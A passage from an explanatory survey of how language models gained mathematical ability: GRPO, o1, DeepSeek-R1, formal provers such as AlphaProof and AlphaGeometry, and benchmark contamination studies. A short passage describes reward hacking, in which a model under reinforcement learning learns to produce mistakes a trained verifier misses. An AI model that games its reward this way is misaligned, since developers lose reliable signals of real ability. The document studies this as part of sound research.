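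Alibaba combined several of these methods in Qwen2.5-Math, which it released in September 2024. An earlier Qwen model wrote training material for the new one. Alibaba also trained a reward model, which scores solutions, and used it to choose which of the model's solutions to train on. The improved model then produced better solutions, which Alibaba used to improve the reward model, and the process was repeated. Finally, Alibaba used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning.

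### How GRPO uses right and wrong attempts

Filtering throws away wrong attempts, while reinforcement learning can also learn from them. Zelikman and colleagues explain that their loop approximates a simple kind of reinforcement learning that changes the model's parameters by an amount proportional to the average, over many attempts, of

r × ∇ log p(attempt)

Here r is the reward, which is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The second factor is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. A wrong attempt therefore has no effect.

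Wrong attempts do have an effect if each reward is measured against the average. This is how group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works, a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. If the model makes eight attempts and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

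| Correct attempts out of eight | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Because each attempt's reward is compared with the mean for all eight attempts at the problem, a rare success affects training more than a common one. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The most useful problems are those the model solves only some of the time.

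GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one update. Let ρ be the probability of an attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The contribution of each attempt to the training goal is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − βD

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a correct attempt adds nothing more to the goal once it has become 20 percent more likely. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

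The older standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), gets its baseline from a second model that predicts the reward. This model is usually about as large as the one being trained, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation by replacing it with a group average. These savings seem to be GRPO's main advantage. DeepSeek later found that carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO on MATH.

In their first test of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, Shao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-Instruct on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, with 64 attempts per question. Its score rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH. It also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent on a set of Chinese school problems that were not part of this training. Reinforcement learning still contributed less than training on worked solutions, which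 had raised the MATH score from 36.2 to 46.8 percent in the previous stage.

### Why mathematics is well suited to this training

In that test of GRPO, the rewards came from a trained model, which could make mistakes. For many mathematical problems, a program can instead compare the final answer with the answer key. Researchers call a reward based on this kind of check a verifiable reward. The check costs almost nothing, so a developer can run it on millions of attempts without paying people to read them.

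A simple rule is also harder to exploit than a trained reward model. When developers use a verifier to choose among finished solutions, an occasional wrong solution with a high score does limited damage. But in reinforcement learning, the high score makes similar solutions more likely, so the model can learn to produce the mistakes that the verifier misses, which is called reward hacking. Better human labels can't completely prevent this, since even the step labels that OpenAI paid people to write were wrong about 20 percent of the time, according to an estimate that Shao and colleagues cite.

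Mathematics also offers many problems at every level of difficulty, and most answers are harder to guess than those to multiple-choice questions. But checking only the answer rewards bad reasoning when it happens to reach the right answer, and it excludes proofs unless they are in a formal language that a computer can check.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1 and o3

OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024 and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to think productively in a chain of thought. According to the company, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or how it calculated the rewards. It also showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

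The scores suggest that the training produced gains that voting could not. This table includes o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released at the same time.

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote over 64 attempts | MATH, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 60.3% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 85.5% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 94.8% |

Voting over 64 attempts added only 4 points to GPT-4o's AIME score, and the result was still 61 points below o1's score with a single attempt. The comparison does not control for computation, since one o1 attempt can be much longer than one by GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say whether the two models started from the same pretrained model, so some of the gap could come from differences in pretraining.

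OpenAI published two graphs of o1's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME. In one, accuracy rose smoothly with the computation used for reinforcement learning, and in the other, with the computation o1 used to answer. Both graphs plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains in accuracy required multiplying the computation. The graphs do not show how much each use of computation contributed to o1's lead over GPT-4o.

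In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and reported a score of 96.7 percent on AIME 2024, equivalent to missing one of the 30 problems on that year's two exams. OpenAI again gave few details of the training, so outsiders could not tell what had changed.

### DeepSeek's public account

Much more became public in January 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published *DeepSeek-R1*, a version of which later appeared in *Nature*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They first trained it with reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate, and called the resulting model R1-Zero.

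The mathematical training set had 26,000 problems, ranging from exam questions to olympiad problems. Every answer was a number, an expression or an equation, and the researchers left out proofs because they are hard to check. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the key and 0 otherwise. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate, marked sections. The training also included programming, science and logic problems with similar automatic checks.

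R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its average single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7 percent.

R1-Zero's solutions also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens as the model began to check its work and try other methods, although the researchers had not rewarded length. While solving an equation with nested square roots, one intermediate version stopped, wrote "wait" several times and started again from the original equation. The researchers report that the use of "wait" in such passages rose suddenly during training.

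The longer solutions probably explain part of the rise in accuracy. After 8,200 steps, the researchers doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's attempts to 65,536 tokens, and both its score and the average length jumped. Reinforcement learning had therefore also taught the model to use more computation when answering. Because score and length rose together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better reasoning per token and how much from using more tokens.

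The claim that R1-Zero learned without worked solutions applies only to its reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and that some web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model could already solve some AIME problems. If every problem had been as hard for it as the average AIME problem, 93 percent of its groups of 16 attempts would have included at least one success.

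R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, a more practical model, DeepSeek alternated between worked examples and reinforcement learning:

| Stage | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Training on thousands of long, readable solutions | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 74.0% |
| Training on selected solutions and general examples | 78.1% |
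| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% |

For the third stage, DeepSeek filtered the model's own solutions and combined them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The extra stages improved R1's readability and general usefulness much more than its mathematics. R1 scored only 2 points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME and 9 points lower on problems from the Chinese national olympiad.

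### Passing on long reasoning through examples

In the first stage of R1's training, a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 percent to 59.0 percent. DeepSeek made most of these examples by taking correct solutions from R1-Zero and having people and another model rewrite them more clearly. Relatively few examples were enough for the base model to learn the way of working through problems that R1-Zero had developed through reinforcement learning.

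Distillation means training one model on the output of another. DeepSeek used it to transfer R1's reasoning to several smaller models, which then outperformed versions with ordinary post-training. Distillation takes much less compute than repeating the reinforcement learning, because the small model doesn't have to discover good solutions by trial and error. However, it requires a stronger model that has already been trained.

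Distillation also makes it harder to identify what caused progress. A small model can improve greatly with little extra training compute, but a larger model may have made millions of attempts to produce the small model's training examples.

### New ability or greater reliability

Reinforcement learning may have produced R1-Zero's large gain by teaching the model to solve new problems, or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, measuring both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

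The models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher when given one attempt per problem, in one case by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematical test. On undergraduate science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

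Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain this by reading the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had sound solutions to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the AIME sample is too small to rule out some effect there.

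Training can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem while lowering its score with 256 attempts. Suppose that on each attempt, a base model has a 20 percent chance of solving each of 60 problems in a set of 100, a 1 percent chance on each of another 20, and no chance on the rest. It solves about 12 percent of the problems with one attempt and 78 percent with 256. If training raises its chance on the first 60 problems to 70 percent but lowers its chance on the other 20 to 0.05 percent, the model solves about 42 percent with one attempt but only 62 percent with 256.

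This can happen because the model gets most of its rewards from problems it already solves fairly often. Training strengthens the methods that work on those problems, possibly making the model less likely to try unusual methods that would occasionally solve a harder one. Shao and colleagues found a milder version in 2024, when reinforcement learning improved DeepSeekMath's results with voting but not its pass@k. Yue and colleagues found that making the trained models' attempts more varied recovered only some of the loss. Using 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8 also helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models were given many attempts.

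The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm seemed to matter little. Yue and colleagues compared six, including PPO and GRPO, and measured how far each trained model's single-attempt score fell short of the base model's score with 256 attempts. On new problems similar to those in training, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. Reinforcement learning had therefore made only part of the base model's existing ability available in a single attempt.

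With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Because R1 was much stronger, the smaller model could learn methods from its solutions that it would hardly ever have found by itself.

The main objection to the more pessimistic reading is that the reinforcement learning in these experiments may have been too short or too narrow. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether much more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers reported that a small model trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks solved some problems that its starting model had failed in every attempt.

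An earlier experiment also gave evidence that this kind of training can build skills in stages. Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J on addition, and at first it almost always failed on numbers with three or more digits. Without hints, it generally learned each length only after it could add numbers one digit shorter. Mastering an easier problem can therefore help a model learn one that was initially too hard. But addition uses the same procedure at every length, while a competition problem may need an idea that none of the easier problems use.

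In short runs on small and medium-sized models, reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The longer runs give some reason to think it can also extend those abilities, particularly when the training problems are only slightly too hard for the model. It is much less clear how often this happens in the strongest models of 2026, because a proper test needs the model from before reinforcement learning, which companies such as OpenAI don't normally release.

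Even if the gain is only in reliability, it matters a lot for the scores from 2024, because a right answer that turns up once in 256 attempts will rarely win a vote. In the example above, training raised the chance of a correct answer from 20 to 70 percent on 60 problems, which is enough for the right answer to win almost every time.

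## What formal proof systems contributed

Reinforcement learning on final answers does not cover proofs. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and since 2020 researchers have trained language models to write such proofs. This work produced the silver-medal result at the 2024 IMO, while the high scores on GSM8K, MATH and the AIME came from models that reason in ordinary language.

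### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a programming language that also works as a proof assistant. This short theorem and proof, in an older version of Lean, comes from Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*:

```
example (a b : ℝ) (h₀ : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 :=
begin
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
end
```

The first line states the theorem that if a and b are real numbers and a² + b² = 2, then ab is at most 1. The proof is the line between "begin" and "end". It runs a tactic (a small program that builds part of a proof) called nlinarith and gives it the facts that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The last fact matters most because expanding it gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2. The tactic can do this algebra but could not prove the theorem without the hint, which came from GPT-f, a language model from OpenAI.

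Tactics build a complete record of the argument, from the axioms to the conclusion. The kernel, the part of Lean that users have to trust, then checks that record. Tactics sometimes produce incorrect proofs, and language models often do, but the kernel rejects them. This check is a much better training signal than comparing final answers, because a lucky guess gets no reward. It is also better than a trained verifier, which a model can learn to fool.

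However, the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found discrepancies between the formal and English versions of more than half the problems in a widely used test. Some formal problems contain contradictory assumptions. If a statement assumes both x > 2 and x < 1, for example, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

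### Why formal proofs were scarce

Few mathematicians write formal proofs, because doing so is slow. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) reports that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns stacking spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Mathlib, the main Lean library, had about 27,000 theorems in 2022. Google DeepMind later extracted about 5 million tokens of proof steps from Mathlib to train a model, while DeepSeek's collection of ordinary mathematical text was 24,000 times larger than that dataset.

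Writing a formal statement takes much less work than writing a formal proof. Zheng and colleagues found that a trained person needs about 15 minutes to formalize the statement of a competition problem. Because Lean can check any proof a model produces, researchers could collect statements and use the model to search for the proofs.

### From GPT-f to HyperTree Proof Search

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, a language model that proves theorems in Metamath, a proof assistant with no tactics. Metamath's only operation is to apply a known theorem by substituting expressions for its variables. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, for example, one can first prove that both sides equal 4 + 1. The expression 4 + 1 does not appear in the goal, so the prover has to invent it, which language models can do.

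GPT-f worked backwards from the theorem. It proposed 32 possible steps, and Metamath rejected the invalid ones. Each remaining step replaced the goal with new subgoals, and the search continued from the subgoals the model rated most promising. GPT-f proved 56 percent of a set of theorems it had not seen in training, compared with 21 percent for the best earlier system. It also found new short proofs that the Metamath community added to its library.

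Most of those theorems were general results from the library, not competition problems. Zheng and colleagues therefore created miniF2F, a set of 488 formal statements from school mathematics and competitions, half of them for testing. In 2021, with one attempt per problem, GPT-f proved 1.3 percent of the test problems in Metamath and 24.6 percent in Lean. The difference probably comes from Lean's tactics, which can replace hundreds of small steps. A program with no neural network that tried a fixed list of tactics proved 18.0 percent, so Lean's own automation could do most of what GPT-f did.

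Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-f's formal proofs with GPT-3's answers in English. GPT-f proved 51 percent of the algebra problems they took from MATH, while GPT-3 had correctly answered only 6 percent of MATH's algebra problems. But a formal statement usually includes the answer, and the model only has to prove it. A simple program proved 31 percent of the formal problems, so the comparison greatly overstates GPT-f's advantage in reasoning.

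OpenAI next tried to improve GPT-f by training it on its own proofs. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues gave the model a large set of statements of varying difficulty, because a model learns nothing from theorems that are far too hard. Go programs avoid this problem by playing themselves, which always gives them an opponent of the right strength, but a theorem has no opponent. The model searched for proofs, Lean checked them, and the researchers retrained the model on the successful ones and repeated the process. This method, called expert iteration, resembles the STaR loop from the same year, except that Lean checked every step, while STaR checked only the final answer.

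The new model proved 36.6 percent of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts at each. A better test of the method used 5,600 computer-generated inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. With expert iteration, the model eventually proved six at the hardest level, although the researchers had given it no proofs at that level. It proved none at that level through repeated attempts without retraining. This suggests that training on checked proofs can extend what a model can do, at least when hard problems are built out of easier ones. On real competition problems, the model could rarely combine more than two or three non-trivial steps.

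Longer proofs need a better search, because one tactic can create several subgoals that all need proofs. For example, if n ≤ m and the goal is n + k ≤ m + k, Lean's induction tactic leaves two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. In HyperTree Proof Search, which Lample and colleagues developed at Meta, a second model estimates the chance of proving each subgoal, and the program multiplies these chances. A tactic that leaves two subgoals with chances of 90 and 30 percent therefore scores 27 percent, below a tactic that leaves one subgoal with a chance of 50 percent.

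This method proved 65.4 percent of a set of unseen Metamath theorems. The score rose to 82.6 percent when the system also trained on proofs it had found for those same theorems, so the higher score doesn't measure performance on unseen theorems. The method also proved 41.0 percent of the miniF2F test problems.

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) describes a way to guide an automated prover with proofs written in English. A person or a language model first drafts the proof. A language model then turns the draft into a formal outline for the proof assistant Isabelle, and the prover fills in the gaps. To prove that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, for instance, a draft might rewrite the difference as 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28, which leaves the prover only some algebra to check. The draft can contain mistakes as long as it leads to a useful outline. The outlines raised the prover's score on miniF2F from 20.9 to 39.3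 percent.

Scores continued to rise in 2024, as the results collected in *REAL-Prover* (2025) show. The table lists Lean systems only.

| System | Year | Searches per problem | miniF2F test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | 2021 | 8 | 29.2% |
| GPT-f with expert iteration | 2022 | 64 | 36.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | 2022 | 64 | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 2024 | 32 | 63.5% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 2024 | 256 | 65.9% |

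The searches differ in size as well as number, so the table shows the trend better than it ranks the methods.

### How AlphaGeometry works

Lean's library lacked many of the concepts needed for olympiad geometry. For AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, used a narrower formal language made for geometry. The program combines a rule engine with a small language model:

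1. The rule engine derives every fact it can from the given ones. It applies geometric rules and also solves equations between angles, lengths and ratios. By taking logarithms, it turns AB/CD = EF/GH into a linear equation, which is easy to combine with others.
2. If the engine hasn't reached the conclusion, the language model proposes an auxiliary point, such as the midpoint of a side.
3. The engine starts again with the new point. The two continue to alternate until they find a proof or reach a limit of 16 rounds.

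Suppose AB = AC in a triangle, and the task is to show that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can deduce that the angles at B and C are equal. Choosing such points is hard for people too, because there are infinitely many possibilities and most don't help.

The language model was trained entirely on synthetic data to choose points. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises and had the engine derive everything it could from each. A program then traced each derived fact back to the premises it depended on. Some of these premises introduced points that were needed for the proof but not for stating the result.

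In one example, the program derived that the line AH is perpendicular to BC. The proof uses two other points, D and E, which are not needed to define A, H, B or C. The program turned this into a problem by moving D and E from the premises to the proof, so that the language model would learn to add such points.

Generating AlphaGeometry's training data took 72 hours on 100,000 processors and produced about 500 million examples. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which 9 million included auxiliary points. AlphaGeometry's language model had only 151 million parameters, a tenth as many as the largest GPT-2.

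Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. They compared it mainly with Wu's method, an older technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and decides whether the conclusion follows, without giving a readable proof.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Wu's method | 10 |
| Geometric rules and algebra | 14 |
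| Rules and algebra, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules and algebra, with points from human-written guidelines | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Better algebraic reasoning alone doubled the number of problems the rule engine solved. Adding the trained language model then raised the total by 11, compared with four for the human-written guidelines and one for GPT-4.

The older methods were stronger than this table suggests. In April 2024, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reported that Wu's method could solve 15 of the 30 problems, not 10. Combined with geometric rules and simple algebra, it solved 21, using an ordinary laptop and at most five minutes per problem. AlphaGeometry's lead over programs with no neural network was therefore four problems, a small difference on a test of 30. The methods also complemented each other, as AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solved 27.

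### How AlphaProof works

For other kinds of mathematics, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. The company announced it in July 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) describes the method.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. Researchers first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. To get enough problems for reinforcement learning, they trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate English problems into Lean. This automatic formalisation turned about 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements, with several translations of each.

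Many translations were wrong. On 50 typical IMO problems, the translator was right 60 percent of the time on its first try. But a wrong translation is still a precise statement that is either true or false, so AlphaProof could practise on it. In each attempt, the system tried either to prove or to disprove a statement.

During an attempt, the network suggested tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof would need. A search based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, used these estimates to decide which lines to explore. Lean checked the results, and the network trained on successful proofs and disproofs. The system prioritized new statements and those it solved only some of the time, and spent little effort on those it had mastered. This training took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the translations took another 100,000.

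If a problem remained unsolved, AlphaProof could train further on that problem alone. Gemini wrote variants of it, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof then practised on hundreds of thousands of these variants along with the original. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry:

| Method | Average computation per problem | Problems solved |
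|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Extra training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Extra training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

The first gain of about 10 points took 360 times more computation, and the next took another 100 times more. At the highest setting, AlphaProof solved 76 percent of the number theory problems and 73 percent of the algebra problems, but only 20 percent of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

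### The 2024 olympiad result

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the four proofs by the official rules and gave each full marks, for a total of 28 points. One of the proofs was for Problem 6, which only five contestants had solved.

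Some of the problems require an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof can only prove or disprove a statement that already includes an answer. Gemini therefore generated 500 possible answers to each of these problems. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99 percent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 percent of those to Problem 2, but only 7 percent of those to Problem 6. It then searched for proofs of the remaining answers.

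People translated the problems into formal language for AlphaProof, a step human contestants don't need. Their help probably made little difference to its score, because in a side experiment the automatic translator correctly formalised the three problems that AlphaProof solved. Translation can still be a serious obstacle, as when experts failed to formalise one of the combinatorics problems on the first day.

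The extra time matters more. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGeometry 2 needed only 19 seconds once it had the formal version of its problem. But each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of extra training on variants of the problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. The proofs were good enough for a silver-medal score, but the systems could not have produced them all within the contest's time limit.

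### Formal and informal methods at the end of 2024

By the end of 2024, language models that reason in English, such as o1, were ahead on problems with short answers, and they needed no translation into a formal language. But Hubert and colleagues cite later studies that found language models still had limited ability to write olympiad proofs. GPT-4 had produced no correct English proofs for the 30 geometry problems.

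Formal systems were ahead of informal models on proofs, but they covered less of mathematics. They needed a formal version of each problem and a library that defined its concepts, which partly explains why geometry required a separate program. Informal models could attempt any problem and learn from far more text, but someone had to check their arguments.

The formal systems relied heavily on informal ones. AlphaProof was trained on ordinary mathematical text before Lean proofs, and Gemini translated AlphaProof's training problems into Lean, guessed answers and wrote variants. Google DeepMind also tried a Gemini system that reasoned in ordinary language on the 2024 olympiad problems. The company said the results showed great promise but did not publish a score.

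Since then, developers have combined the two approaches more closely. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both from 2025, are language models that write explanations in ordinary language alongside Lean code. They proved 80.7 and 88.9 percent of the miniF2F test problems, well above the best 2024 scores listed in *REAL-Prover*. On harder problems from the Putnam competition, they proved only 1.6 and 5.3 percent, while AlphaProof proved 27.9 percent with two TPU-minutes per problem. Language models also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with proofs in ordinary English, which people still had to mark.

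A system that turns an English problem into a checked proof must also translate the problem correctly into formal language. Ospanov and colleagues tested this whole process and found a best accuracy of about 40 percent on the original miniF2F problems. The best accuracy rose to 70 percent after they corrected the formal and English statements, so errors in the benchmark explained much of the shortfall. They attribute much of the remaining failure to a poor match between the models that translate problems and the models that prove them.

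## Whether the gains were real

A higher score is evidence of better mathematical reasoning only if the problems are new to the model. This is doubtful for GSM8K, MATH and the AIME, because their problems and solutions were online before developers trained the best models of 2024. The training data may have included test problems or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. If contamination explains most of the gains since 2019, models mainly got better at recalling solutions rather than at reasoning.

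### How scores can rise without better mathematics

A model that has seen a test problem may simply reproduce the answer. Developers such as DeepSeek try to prevent this by deleting training passages that overlap with the tests. But this filtering misses paraphrases and translations, and few companies let outsiders search their training data.

Developers can also raise a score without leaked test problems. GSM8K and MATH come with thousands of training problems in the same style as the test problems, and OpenAI included some of these in GPT-4's pretraining text. The MetaMath researchers trained models on rewritten versions as well. A developer can also compare many versions of a model and release the one that does best on a famous test. These practices are legitimate, but they can raise the score on that test much more than they improve the model's ability to solve other problems.

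### A new copy of GSM8K

If a model scores well because it memorized the test problems, its score should fall on new problems of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers, and kept GSM1k private.

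The comparison between GSM8K and GSM1k works only if the two sets are equally hard. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they were right 22 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. In a timed test, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k is probably no harder.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
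|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral-7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3-8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |

The largest drop was 8 points, and the strongest models' scores hardly changed. But the size of the drop depends on the worked examples in the prompt. With different examples, Llama 3-8B Instruct lost only 2.3 points, while a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 3.5 instead of 0.5.

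Memorization of test problems seems to explain part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test problems tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Math-Shepherd model lost 7 points although it gave the test problems a fairly low probability. Llemma's public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, yet its score barely fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers overfitted their models to GSM8K indirectly, by training on similar problems or choosing model versions based on their GSM8K scores.

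The strongest models may have held up because their developers cleaned the data more carefully, or because the models had learned arithmetic so well that they didn't need memory. The results for Mistral's models favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only one that showed no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

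Altering old problems is an easier way to get new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It also made harder versions with two extra conditions, such as a discount on phone bills over $10, and versions with an extra clause that doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
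|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3-8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems had little effect on the strongest models' scores. Most of the 25 models scored somewhat higher on the original problems than on the new versions, which could be a sign of contamination. But all the models were tested on the same 100 original problems, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would show a drop even without contamination. Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that the drop is not significant under a more suitable statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions.

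The same model's score also varied between sets of 100 new versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign of fragile reasoning. However, random errors are enough to explain the variation, because a model with a 79 percent chance of solving each problem would show a standard deviation of about 4 points between such sets, and Gemma's was 3.

Irrelevant clauses were a much bigger problem and affected every model. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause mostly didn't help.

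GPT-4o and o1-preview did well with new numbers, so this is not good evidence that the models had memorised GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training problems contained only necessary information, so a model could learn to use every number it was given. That habit works on nearly all school problems but fails on problems with irrelevant information. A high GSM8K score therefore overstates how well a model can decide what matters in a messier problem.

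Later studies suggest that the weakness is real but can be reduced. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that errors increased with the number of irrelevant details, and faster on problems that needed more steps. Training on problems with difficult distractions made models more robust. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open models tested on logic puzzles stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and at least three made no mistakes with 128. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65 percent accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules, so training a model to reason at length does not reliably solve the problem. Irrelevant rules in a logic puzzle may also be easier to ignore than a misleading clause in a story.

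### Altered competition problems

Contamination is a bigger worry for MATH, whose problems come from well-known competitions. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues rewrote MATH problems as templates with changeable numbers. Zhang and colleagues say the results suggest substantial contamination, even in frontier models.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates changes to the hardest MATH problems that preserve the original solution method from changes that break it. For example, completing the square gives the smallest value of x² + 6x. The method still works if the 6 becomes an 8, but it fails if x² becomes x⁴, even though the problem looks almost the same. On problems changed so that the original method fails, o1-mini lost about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Some of the loss must come from the new problems being harder, so it is best read as an upper limit on the effect of memorised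 methods.

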